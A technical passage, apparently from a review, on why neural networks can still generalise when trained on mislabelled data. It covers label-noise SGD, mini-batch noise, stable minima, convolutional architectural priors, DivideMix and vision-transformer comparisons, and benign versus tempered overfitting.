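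$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma_p\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each of $d$ dimensions. The theorems cover the case where $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is small, so that a two-layer convolutional network fits each example's own noise faster than it learns the shared signal.

Under these conditions, standard gradient descent can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, but its test error is at least 24%. Label-noise gradient descent flips each label independently with a small probability $p$ at every step. Its training loss stays well above zero, but with high probability its test error falls to at most $2\exp(-Cd/n^2)$ for some constant $C$, which is very small when $d$ is much larger than $n^2$.

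At first, signal learning and noise memorisation both grow exponentially, and memorisation grows faster, but the label flips then limit it. Once the network gives an example's listed label a probability of 0.9, an ordinary step reinforces that label with strength 0.1, whereas a step with the label flipped counteracts it with strength 0.9. One flip can undo about nine ordinary steps, and at a flip rate of 10% there is one flip for every nine ordinary steps, so memorisation of each example fluctuates around a constant level. A few flips in one step disturb signal learning much less because all examples contribute to it. Huang and colleagues prove that signal learning continues to grow exponentially until it determines the predictions on new inputs.

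They tested this on 200 synthetic training examples in 2,000 dimensions, with a flip rate of 10% and 2,000 training steps. Standard gradient descent reached a training loss near zero, but memorisation far exceeded signal learning and test performance was poor. With label flips, the training loss fluctuated around 0.5 and test accuracy rose steadily. The signal had length 2 and the noise variance was 0.25, so $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ was 1.6, near the edge of the weak-signal regime. In further runs with 100 to 700 examples and signal-to-noise ratios from 0.03 to 0.10, label flips gave perfect test accuracy over a wider range of settings than standard training did.

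Randomly flipping labels at each step might also help on a dataset with fixed errors, since it limits how firmly a network can memorise any listed label. But a dog mislabelled "ship" would still have that label in 90% of the steps, and the theorem doesn't cover datasets with fixed errors.

### Noise from mini-batches alone

Most training runs do not perturb labels, so the choice of batch is their only source of noise from the data. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, show that this noise can also make sharp solutions unstable. For squared loss, the covariance of the noise is roughly $2L(\theta)G(\theta)/B$, where $B$ is the batch size and $G$ is close to the Hessian when the loss is small. The covariance is therefore proportional to the loss and largest in sharp directions.

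Near a solution with zero loss, a small displacement raises the loss, which increases the noise, which displaces the parameters further. If the current loss is $L_t$, the noise alone adds at least

$$\frac{\eta^2\mu_0}{B}\,\lVert H\rVert_F^2\,L_t$$

to the expected loss after the next step. Here $\lVert H\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian, and $\mu_0$ measures how well the noise aligns with sharp directions. When the factor in front of $L_t$ exceeds 1, the displacement grows exponentially and SGD leaves the solution. A stable solution must therefore satisfy

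$$\lVert H\rVert_F \le \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{B}{\mu_0}}.$$

Cutting the batch size to a quarter halves this limit. The alignment was close to 1 in the convolutional networks that Wu and colleagues measured, and it hardly changed as the networks grew more than a hundredfold.

Gradient noise offers limited protection against fixed wrong labels, because it vanishes once the network fits every label. HaoChen and colleagues point out that mini-batch SGD started at an exact fit stays there, however badly that solution generalises. The noise is strong when a network predicts the true classes and has not fitted the wrong labels, because its training loss is then high. With two classes and 30% wrong labels, a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.7 has an average squared output error of 0.21, which falls to almost zero after memorisation. A preference for low gradient noise could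 therefore favour memorisation.

Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derive such a preference for SGD with momentum $\beta$, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step. Averaged over batch orders, mini-batch noise acts like an extra term in the loss,

$$\frac{\eta\beta}{2(1-\beta)(1+\beta)}\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{B},$$

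where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradients of individual examples. The term penalises disagreement between gradients, and wrong labels increase that disagreement until the network memorises them.

The analysis mainly concerns Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Two settings, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, determine how much weight these averages give to older gradients. With large batches, raising $\beta_2$ pushes training towards sharper regions, which supports keeping $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ close together. With small batches the effect reverses, which supports the common defaults of 0.9 and 0.999. Experiments with language models agreed with these predictions, but they concerned sharpness and ordinary overfitting, and none used wrong labels.

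### Large steps and sharp solutions

A high learning rate can prevent gradient descent from settling in sharp minima, even without random batches. Near a minimum, a gradient step multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature $h$ by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training moves away from it. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle only where every curvature is at most 20.

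Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, apply this to noise that is fixed in the dataset. They consider regression with a single input variable, full-batch gradient descent and a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Each label is the true value plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Such a network computes a function made of straight segments, and the total change in slope measures how jagged it is. If a stable solution fits the training labels at least as well as the true function does, then

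$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta} - \frac12 + \tilde O(\sigma).$$

The weight $g$ is large in the middle of the data and close to zero at the ends. The $\tilde O$ notation omits logarithmic factors and the width of the input range.

Fitting every noisy label would violate this limit. With $n$ evenly spaced inputs, neighbouring labels differ by about $\sigma$ over a distance of about $1/n$, so the slopes are of order $\sigma n$. The slope has to change by about that much at the majority of the $n$ points, so the changes add up to order $\sigma n^2$. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle on an interpolating solution unless the learning rate is of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, however many hidden units the network has.

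Away from the ends of the data, the squared error of a stable solution falls at nearly the rate $n^{-4/5}$, which is the best possible rate for functions with a bounded total change in slope. Ten times as much data reduces the error about sixfold. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds a solution that fits well enough for the result to apply, though it did find one in their experiments. Very large steps also increase the error, because the stable functions become too smooth to follow the true one.

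Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extend the analysis to inputs spread uniformly over a ball in $d$ dimensions. The gap between training and test error still vanishes as the dataset size $n$ grows, at a rate of at least $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$ up to logarithmic factors. But they also prove that, in the worst case, the gap cannot shrink faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. Even at this faster rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data in ten dimensions and about $10^{15}$ times as much in 100. For solutions with small weights, which weight decay favours, the gap shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it.

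Flatness fails as a regulariser in high dimensions because a ReLU can be active on only a few training inputs. The Hessian averages over the whole dataset, so such a unit adds little curvature even if its weights are large. Its contribution depends on the square of the share of inputs that activate it, so a unit active on 1% of the inputs counts at most about a hundredth as much as one active on 10%. A high-dimensional ball has so many directions that ReLU units can isolate almost any small group of points. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

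An experiment with 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions showed that large steps alone do not always prevent overfitting. The noise had variance 1, and the network had 2,048 hidden units. With a learning rate of 0.9, gradient descent reached the flat region that the theory describes, but each unit was active on at most 10% of the data. The squared error was about 1.1, roughly the variance of the noise, so the network had fitted much of the noise. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055. Overfitting may be worse on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, but real images vary in far fewer ways than that, so the worst case may overstate the problem.

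Applying these results to classification raises another difficulty. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the curvature that an example contributes is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of its listed label. This product is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. A classifier that has memorised its labels with high confidence can therefore be in a flat region, where large steps do not prevent training from settling.

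### Batch size and learning rate with fixed errors

Experiments on corrupted datasets conflict on whether more SGD noise helps. In *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) found that it does, and they argue that the strength of the noise depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/B$. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network trained with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 had almost the same learning curve as one trained at the same ratio, with a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 640.

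They then trained a fully connected network on MNIST with random labels on 25% or 50% of the examples, using batch sizes from 25 to 1,000 and learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1. They compared the networks after each had fitted at least 99.9% of the random labels. A higher $\eta/B$ gave better validation accuracy and flatter solutions, with a correlation of −0.58 between the ratio and the norm of the Hessian. This is the best direct evidence that SGD noise improves accuracy after interpolation, but most labels were still correct (at most 45% were wrong if the random labels came from all ten classes).

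Rolnick and colleagues found the opposite in experiments with diluted labels. For a convolutional network with two layers on MNIST, accuracy held up better under label noise as the batch size rose from 32 to 256. They explain this by the gradients of the random labels, which cancel more completely in larger batches. With 20 random labels for each clean one, a batch of 128 contains only about six guaranteed correct labels. An eightfold increase in batch size raises the signal relative to the sampling noise by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. This agrees with their result for the noisy loss $H_\alpha$, which removes sampling noise altogether.

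Lower learning rates also worked better as label noise rose. For a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate on clean data was 1, but training at that rate became unstable with noisy labels. The optimiser, AdaDelta, adapts its own step sizes, so these rates are not directly comparable with $\eta$ in the theorems. Even so, both results suggest that less noise in the updates is better when labels are noisy.

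The results probably disagree because the experiments measured different things. Jastrzębski and colleagues compared networks that had memorised their labels, where noise could affect which memorising solution they reached. In Rolnick and colleagues' main design, each image appeared many times with conflicting labels, so the networks could not memorise them all. Because an image's label changed between appearances, the corruption resembled the fresh perturbations of label-noise SGD. At such high noise levels, there was little memorisation for a regulariser to prevent, and the main difficulty was detecting a weak signal.

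### How much credit SGD noise deserves

Early learning doesn't need random batches. The theorems for linear classifiers and clustered data in the previous two sections assume full-batch gradient descent. Liu and Lu also used full-batch training, mostly with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Their larger networks learned the rule of modular addition internally even with up to 80% of labels wrong, although the networks' outputs followed the wrong labels. Networks can also generalise when they are drawn at random, without an optimiser, from those that fit the training labels, as a later section describes.

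The noise usually doesn't prevent memorisation either. Every network in Jastrzębski and colleagues' comparison, including those trained with small batches and high learning rates, fitted its random labels. Baygorrea and Gomes's networks, trained with Adam at a constant learning rate, memorised 96% to 98% of wrong labels at every corruption rate from 20% to 80%. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 eventually fitted nearly all its labels at each level of symmetric label noise, while its clean test accuracy rose and then fell.

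SGD noise therefore explains little of the high accuracy of networks stopped early on heavily corrupted data, where larger batches seem to help. It more plausibly explains some of the accuracy that remains after interpolation, but the evidence comes from MNIST with a majority of correct labels. A stronger test would be to train the same network on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, using full and small batches with separately tuned learning rates. If the small-batch networks still had higher clean test accuracy after fitting every label, the benefit would extend to datasets in which most labels are wrong.

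## The architectural prior of convolutional networks

Even before training, a network's architecture determines which functions it can learn from few examples. Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments showed that convolutional networks can still fit noise. But when Rolnick and colleagues diluted MNIST's correct labels with noisy ones, their convolutional network performed far better than networks without convolutions. The architecture therefore favours some functions over others, which helps only if those functions suit the task.

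### Local filters, shared weights and pooling

In a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit in the first layer has its own weight for every input value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so each unit needs 3,072 weights. A convolutional filter covers only a small patch, typically 3 × 3 pixels, and needs 27 weights. The layer applies the same filter at every position $(i,j)$:

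$$z_{ij} = \sum_{a=-1}^{1}\sum_{b=-1}^{1}\sum_{c=1}^{3} w_{abc}\; x_{i+a,\,j+b,\,c},$$

where $x$ holds the pixel values, $c$ is the colour channel and $w$ holds the filter's weights.

Because the weights are shared, each image contributes to the filter's gradient from all 1,024 positions. A filter that learns to detect an ear in the top left corner also detects one in the bottom right. An MLP has to learn the two cases separately, from different examples.

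Pooling layers then lower the resolution by taking the largest or the average value in each neighbourhood. Many convolutional networks end with global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image. This preserves how strongly a feature is present but discards most information about its location.

Together, these choices make it easy to learn functions that depend on local patterns wherever they occur, such as whether a photograph contains fur, and hard to learn functions that depend on exact position or on combinations of scattered pixels. Rearranging the pixels of every image in a dataset in the same random way removes most of a convolutional network's advantage over an MLP. An MLP with random starting weights learns just as well as before, because its design treats neighbouring and distant pixels alike.

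Symmetric label noise multiplies the number of examples a learner needs, because it shrinks the true class's lead over the other classes. A network that needs few clean examples for a task can therefore tolerate more noise before its training set becomes too small.

### Alignment between a network and a task

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, define the fit between architecture and task by the number of examples needed. Suppose that the true function $f$ consists of steps $f_1,\dots,f_n$ and the network $\mathcal N$ of modules $\mathcal N_1,\dots,\mathcal N_n$, each a layer or a block of layers. Let $M(f_j,\mathcal N_j,\epsilon,\delta)$ be the number of examples that module $j$ needs to learn step $j$ to within an error of $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then

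$$\text{Alignment}(\mathcal N, f,\epsilon,\delta) = \max_j\, M(f_j,\mathcal N_j,\epsilon,\delta).$$

A smaller number means better alignment, and the hardest step determines it.

Nobody knows the right steps for classifying photographs, so the definition treats the whole task as one step and measures alignment by the number of clean examples the network needs to learn it. The hypothesis that better alignment brings more robustness then means only that networks which learn a task from fewer clean examples also learn more from noisy ones. This can be tested, but it does not explain why convolutions suit photographs.

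Li and colleagues measure robustness with a probe on the hidden layers. If $h^{(j)}(x)$ is the output of module $j$ and $L$ is a linear model trained on it with a small set of clean labels, the predictive power is

$$P_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(f(x),\, L(h^{(j)}(x))\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is a loss, so lower values are better. In the main image experiments, the clean set is 10% of the training data, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, and the results appear as accuracies.

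Their theorem covers wrong labels that depend on the same features as the true ones. It assumes that the true label is $f(x) = f_r(h(x))$ and the wrong label is $g(x) = g_r(h(x))$, where $h$ computes the shared features and $f_r$ is linear. If annotators label deer as horses, for example, a network has to recognise deer to predict either label. Only the last step differs, and a linear model can relearn it from clean labels. If the network is aligned well enough to learn $f$ from $M$ clean examples, the theorem guarantees that training on $M$ partly mislabelled ones can produce features with a predictive power of at most $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$. The clean set must contain more examples than there are features. The theorem allows any share of wrong labels below 100%.

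The theorem assumes that the network is trained one module at a time, with the correct output for each step available as a label. In the proof, the early modules learn from the true values of $h(x)$, which no ordinary dataset contains. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in standard training, the network has to learn the features from the final labels alone. The theorem also does not cover symmetric noise, since a label drawn at random is not a function of the input's features.

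### CIFAR-10 accuracy after memorisation

Li and colleagues trained a four-layer MLP, a network with nine convolutional layers, and an 18-layer convolutional residual network (ResNet-18) until each fitted nearly all its noisy labels. The table shows their accuracy on clean test data for uniform noise under the all-class convention.

| Corruption rate | Correct labels | MLP | Nine-layer convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
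|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 51.8% | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| 50% | 55% | 41.0% | 55.7% | 58.5% |
| 80% | 28% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| 90% | 19% | 25.6% | 17.1% | 17.2% |

The convolutional networks lead by about 30 percentage points at 20% corruption, but the MLP is ahead at 80% and 90%. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 still leads at 80% corruption, with 11.5% against the MLP's 7.0%, and falls behind only at 90%, with 3.9% against 4.9%.

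On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of both convolutional networks stays within four points of the share of correct labels, roughly as it would for a classifier that copies the label of the closest training image. This suggests that the convolutional networks are good at recognising which images belong to the same class, but after memorisation they reproduce individual labels and no longer average over many. The MLP is worse at recognising this, which lowers its accuracy when most labels are correct. Its predictions may still blend the labels of several training images, which would help when most labels are wrong. The accuracies are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

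The prior's effect is easier to see before memorisation and in the hidden layers. At 80% and 90% corruption, ResNet-18's best-epoch accuracies in the DivideMix paper (62.9% and 42.7%) are well above the MLP's final accuracies. Li and colleagues found that the features of fully trained convolutional networks were more predictive than those of MLPs at most corruption rates. A linear model on the MLP's features sometimes did worse than the MLP itself.

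*Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) uses linear probes to test the features from each of the four blocks of a ResNet-18 that had memorised its noisy labels. In general, only the last block's features became less useful for a target task, so the useful features that convolutions provide largely survive moderate noise. At 80% uniform noise, however, the features of all four blocks deteriorated.

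### How much a robust training method gains from the architecture

DivideMix repeatedly splits the training set into examples whose labels seem reliable and examples it treats as unlabelled. Li and colleagues applied it to the same three networks.

| Corruption rate | MLP, standard | MLP, DivideMix | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51.8% | 62.2% | 84.4% | 95.7% |
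| 50% | 41.0% | 55.2% | 58.5% | 94.4% |
| 80% | 32.5% | 34.4% | 27.3% | 92.9% |
| 90% | 25.6% | 28.1% | 17.2% | 75.4% |

At 80% corruption, DivideMix raised accuracy by about 66 points with ResNet-18 and 2 with the MLP. The nine-layer network behaved like ResNet-18, reaching 91.2% accuracy at 80% corruption and 78.2% at 90%. This is the clearest evidence that a convolutional architecture helps even when most labels are wrong. The architecture also helped in standard training, but memorisation hid the benefit. A method that sorts examples by how well a network predicts their labels can work only if the network learns the true classes early in training, and the MLP seems to learn too little about them.

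The gap between the quality of a network's features and the accuracy of its outputs is even larger when labels are flipped. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues changed 80% of the labels to the next class in the list, so the wrong label was four times as common as the right one. ResNet-18 trained with DivideMix then had a clean test accuracy of 0.2%. A linear model trained on its features reached 73.8% with ten clean labels per class and 76.1% with 50, close to the 77.1% of a network trained only on clean labels. The network had learned to distinguish the classes but gave almost all of them the wrong label. The wrong labels here depend on the same features as the true ones, as the theorem requires, and the result holds without the unrealistic training procedure that the theorem assumes.

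On Clothing1M, the set of shopping images with automatic labels, the same approach raised DivideMix's accuracy from 74.8% to 80.5%. The architecture doesn't account for all of this gain, because the network was pretrained on ImageNet and the approach used 50,000 human-verified labels, which were also used to fine-tune the whole network.

### Tasks with a known structure

Graph tasks avoid the problem that nobody knows the right steps for photographs. A graph neural network computes features for each node by combining those of its neighbours, then combines the nodes into one output. Li and colleagues first used the task of finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has:

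$$f(G) = \max_{u}\sum_{v\in N(u)} 1,$$

where $N(u)$ is the set of neighbours of node $u$. A network that already adds over neighbours and takes the maximum over nodes has almost nothing left to learn, since its trainable parts only need to output a constant.

They then added noise with an average of 10 to every training label. The network's own predictions were far off, because noise that does not average to zero shifts them. But a linear model trained on its features with 10% clean labels had a relative error below 5%. The error was 12.7% when the features came from an untrained network, so training on entirely noisy labels had improved the features.

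In a second task, the true label was the largest feature value of any node, and the wrong label was the largest number of neighbours any node had. Two networks had an architecture suited to the true label, and linear models on their features cut the test error by factors of 10 to 1,000 at high corruption rates. A third network, which summed over neighbours, was better suited to the wrong label, and a linear model on its features barely improved on its output.

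Not all of this success comes from training. One of the two well-suited networks, DeepSet, ignores the connections between nodes and so cannot learn the wrong label. A linear model on an untrained DeepSet already had a relative error of about 0.00005%. The architecture computes nearly the right answer with random weights, much as Ketha and Ramaswamy's probe worked on an untrained MNIST network. Li and colleagues give figures for untrained networks only on the graph tasks, so it is unclear how much of the predictive power on CIFAR-10 comes from training.

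### A task that favours the MLP

If robustness depends on alignment, the MLP should be more robust than the convolutional network on a task that suits it better. Li and colleagues built such a task, CIFAR-Easy, by colouring one pixel pink near the top left corner of each CIFAR-10 image. The label is which of ten positions the pixel occupies, regardless of what the photograph shows. Both the MLP and the nine-layer convolutional network reach 100% test accuracy with enough clean examples, but the MLP needs far fewer.

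The design of the networks explains why. An MLP has separate weights for each position, so a single layer can tell the ten positions apart. The convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and ends with global average pooling, which removes most information about position, so it probably has to rely on indirect cues, such as the pixel's distance from the edge of the image.

Li and colleagues tried three kinds of wrong label: labels drawn uniformly at random, labels flipped in a way that depends only on the true class, and the photograph's original CIFAR-10 class. With flipped labels, the two networks' test accuracies differed by less than three points. The table shows clean test accuracy under standard training for the other two kinds.

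| Wrong label | Share of labels replaced | MLP | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 80% | 97.6% | 10.2% |
| Uniform draw | 90% | 86.3% | 10.4% |
| Class of the photograph | 50% | 90.5% | 68.1% |
| Class of the photograph | 75% | 60.2% | 27.0% |
| Class of the photograph | 90% | 31.1% | 13.2% |

With 80% of labels redrawn at random, the MLP was almost perfect and the convolutional network was no better than chance. The same MLP design scored 32.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 at that corruption rate. An architecture's robustness to label noise therefore depends on the task, and convolutional networks have no general advantage.

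In the lower rows of the table, the wrong labels depend on the subject of the photograph. Convolutional networks are good at recognising the subject, so they easily learn the pattern in the wrong labels. Their preference for learnable patterns then makes it harder for them to learn the true labels.

DivideMix can make this worse. With three quarters of the labels replaced by the photograph's class, it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy from 27.0% to 10.5%, and a linear model on the features reached only 15.0%. With half replaced, it raised the network's accuracy from 68.1% to 99.8%. The method probably treated the more common pattern as the correct one. With uniform noise, the MLP trained with DivideMix scored 10% at a corruption rate of 50% but almost 100% at 80%, which Li and colleagues attribute to instability in how the method splits the data.

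In an extreme case, every label was the class of the photograph, so the labels contained no information about the pixel. The MLP's output was at chance, yet a linear model on its features found the pixel's position 99.7% of the time because the MLP had never discarded that information. Good predictive power in a network's features therefore does not prove that the network learned anything about the task from its noisy labels.

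### Human errors as learnable patterns

Human annotators' errors also follow visible features, although less consistently than the errors in CIFAR-Easy. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) trained a 34-layer residual network on the human labels of CIFAR-10N and on synthetic labels with the same rates of confusion between classes. The human labels were harder to learn from, and the network overfitted to features associated with the wrong annotations. The paper attributes this to the fact that annotators tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images.

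*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) estimated which wrong labels networks need to memorise, both in a version of CIFAR-10N with about 17–18% noise and under synthetic noise that depended only on the class. Networks learned more of the human errors than the synthetic ones without memorising them. Some of the human errors formed tight groups, such as a cluster of deer that annotators often labelled as horses. A convolutional network that groups similar animals well can learn that whole cluster as horses, so the same prior that protects it from random errors can make it mislabel new images of similar deer.

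### An untrained network as an image prior

In image restoration, convolutions favour structure over noise. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky reported in *Deep Image Prior* (2018) that a convolutional network can remove noise from a photograph without having seen any other image. The network starts with random weights and a fixed random input, and gradient descent trains it to output the noisy photograph. With enough training it could reproduce all the noise as well, but partway through training its output is close to the clean picture.

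*Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (Heckel and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) studied a simpler generator, the deep decoder, on 100 ImageNet photographs. Stopping after 1,500 steps raised average image quality from 20.6 to 28.1 decibels, which reduced squared error by a factor of roughly 5.6. BM3D, a standard method that also needs no training data, reached 25.5 decibels.

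Their proof uses a network with one hidden layer,

$$G(C) = \mathrm{ReLU}(UC)\,v,$$

where $C$ contains the trainable weights, $v$ is fixed, and $U$ applies a fixed smoothing filter that averages neighbouring pixels. The target is $y = x + z$, a clean signal $x$ plus Gaussian noise $z$. With enough hidden channels, the network stays close to a linear model around its starting weights. The directions in which it learns are then approximately sine and cosine waves $w_i$. After $\tau$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the difference between output and clean signal is roughly

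$$G(C_\tau) - x \approx -\sum_i (1-\eta\sigma_i^2)^\tau \langle w_i, x\rangle w_i \;+\; \sum_i \big[1-(1-\eta\sigma_i^2)^\tau\big]\langle w_i, z\rangle w_i.$$

The first sum is the part of the signal that the network has not yet fitted, and the second is the noise it has already fitted. The smoothing filter determines the values $\sigma_i$, which are large for slow waves and very small for fast ones. Gradient descent therefore fits the slow components long before the fast ones, as in the linear models described earlier.

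Natural images consist mostly of low-frequency waves, while Gaussian noise has equal strength at all frequencies. If the clean signal uses only the $p$ lowest-frequency waves out of $n$, and the filter separates these sharply from the rest, stopping training at the right time leaves at most about $2p/n$ of the noise's energy, apart from small error terms. For $p/n = 0.01$, that is 2%. The proof needs an unrealistically wide network, with a number of channels proportional to $n/\epsilon^8$ for an extra relative error of $\epsilon$. But in numerical tests on a four-layer generator of moderate size, the low-frequency waves also dominated throughout training.

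The fixed filter was essential. Generators with trainable filters fitted a clean image only slightly faster than noise, and very large ones fitted both equally fast. This limits the parallel with image classifiers, whose filters are trainable.

### Why pixel noise differs from label noise

In restoration, the noise is in the values the network has to output, so it resembles label noise. The explanation also resembles the one in the clustered-data theorem, where gradient descent first fits the directions with large singular values.

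The generator's fixed filter averages neighbouring pixels, which builds in the fact that they usually have similar colours. A classifier, by contrast, outputs one label per image and has no filter that averages labels across images. Two photographs of cats may have hardly any pixel values in common, so the network has to learn that they belong together before correct labels on some cat photographs can outweigh a wrong label on another. Convolutions make this learning easier, but only indirectly, through the features they favour.

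The errors also differ. Gaussian noise changes every pixel by a random amount that averages to zero, whereas a wrong label replaces the whole target for one image and leaves the other targets unchanged.

Noise in a classifier's input is a separate problem from noise in its labels. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that specific design choices in vision models affect how well they classify images with added Gaussian noise. The labels of those images are correct, so this result does not show which architecture would learn best from wrong labels.

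### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and uses attention to exchange information between all of them from the first layer on. It shares weights across patches but has no built-in preference for nearby ones, so when trained from scratch on a small dataset, it has a weaker prior for images than a convolutional network. Transformers should do worse with corrupted labels if the convolutional prior protects against them, but might do better if convolutional networks' ability to fit images also speeds up memorisation of wrong labels.

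Han, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Contrastive Co-Transformer*, report a result that favours transformers. They used CIFAR-10 with 45% pair-flip noise, which changes labels to one particular other class. The baseline reached high accuracy in the first epochs and then overfitted, while a compact transformer improved slowly, levelled off and ended with higher accuracy. The comparison is hard to interpret because the paper describes the baseline as a convolutional network in one place and as a three-layer MLP in another. The result is also limited to noise that left most labels correct.

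*Fisher Rank Inflation* tests both architectures with 50% wrong labels on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. It measures how many directions the gradients of individual examples spread over, a number that peaks while a network memorises its labels. The peak came at epoch 52 on average for ResNet-18 and at epoch 101 for a small vision transformer. The transformer's apparently slower memorisation may have nothing to do with attention, because the training setups differed. The transformer trained for 200 epochs and ResNet-18 for 100, each with a learning rate that fell gradually until the end of its run, and both peaks came about halfway through. The networks also used different optimisers.

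Training length matters just as much when comparing accuracies. Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs and got 77.0% clean test accuracy at 50% corruption under the all-class convention. Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored 58.5% at the same rate after memorising its labels. In Sun and colleagues' runs at 25% and 50% corruption, the network predicted the assigned wrong label for only 7–11% of the mislabelled images they checked. A transformer trained too briefly to memorise its labels could look equally robust.

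Sun and colleagues also measured how many loops the data points form in the networks' hidden representations and how long these loops last as the distance threshold grows, combining both in a single value. At epoch 10, more noise went with a lower value for both ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, with rank correlations of −0.97 and −0.96. By epoch 50 the correlation had weakened to −0.23 for ResNet-18 but was unchanged for the transformer. In ResNet-18 the noisy runs overtook the clean ones, but in the deeper ResNet-34, also convolutional, they stayed below throughout, so the results don't show a general difference between convolution and attention.

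Evidence at higher corruption rates comes mainly from Han and colleagues' full method, in which two transformers select examples with likely correct labels for each other and an added loss makes their features for the same image more similar. At 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for Co-teaching, a similar method that uses two convolutional networks. At 80% noise, the advantage over Co-teaching almost disappeared (27.4% against 26.6%), and JoCoR, another method that trains two networks together, reached 27.8%. The gain at 50% may also come from the added loss rather than the transformers. DivideMix reached 92.9% with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, at a nominal noise rate of 80%. The studies may define that rate differently, but a gap of 65 points suggests that the training method matters far more here than the choice between convolution and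 attention.

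## Networks that fit every wrong label and still generalise

Once a convolutional network has memorised its labels, its outputs lose most of the advantage that its architecture gave it early in training. Yet some theorems describe networks that fit every wrong label and still classify new examples almost perfectly. These theorems apply only to data with far more dimensions than examples. In measurements on real networks, memorising wrong labels usually lowers accuracy, and lowers it most when most labels are wrong.

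### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by the test error they approach as the training set grows. Let $R_n$ be the expected error after training on $n$ examples from $K$ equally common classes, and $R^*$ the lowest error that any classifier can reach. Overfitting is

- benign if $R_n$ approaches $R^*$,
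- tempered if $R_n$ approaches a value between $R^*$ and $1-1/K$,
- catastrophic if $R_n$ approaches $1-1/K$, the error of random guessing.

In regression, catastrophic overfitting means that the squared error grows without limit.

Three simple methods illustrate these cases when the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The benign method takes a vote among all training labels, each weighted by one over its distance from the new input. At a training input, that input's own label has infinite weight, so the method fits every label. A short distance away, the other labels together outweigh a wrong one. With 1,000 inputs, a single wrong label in the middle of correct ones determines the prediction only within about 7% of the spacing on either side. With a million inputs, this falls to about 4%.

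Copying the label of the nearest training input is an example of tempered overfitting. Each wrong label causes errors only at points closer to its input than to any other training input. If a fraction $p$ of the labels in a two-class problem is flipped at random, clean test error stays at about $p$, however many training inputs there are.

A single wrong label can badly distort a polynomial fitted through every point, and more data makes the distortion worse. With 11 points, changing the middle label by 1 moves the curve by about 5 halfway between the first two points. With 21 points, the same change moves it by about 1,200.

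### The bias towards large margins

When many classifiers fit the training labels, the training algorithm affects which one a network ends up with. For linear models with squared loss, SGD started at zero finds the solution with the smallest norm. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reviews a similar result for classification. With classes written as $+1$ and $-1$, a linear classifier $w$ fits example $i$ if the score $\tilde y_i\, w\cdot x_i$ is positive. Dividing this score by $\lVert w\rVert$ gives the margin, which is the example's distance from the decision boundary. If some $w$ fits every listed label, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss makes $w$ grow forever, while its direction approaches the solution of

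$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

This solution keeps the closest training example as far from the boundary as possible.

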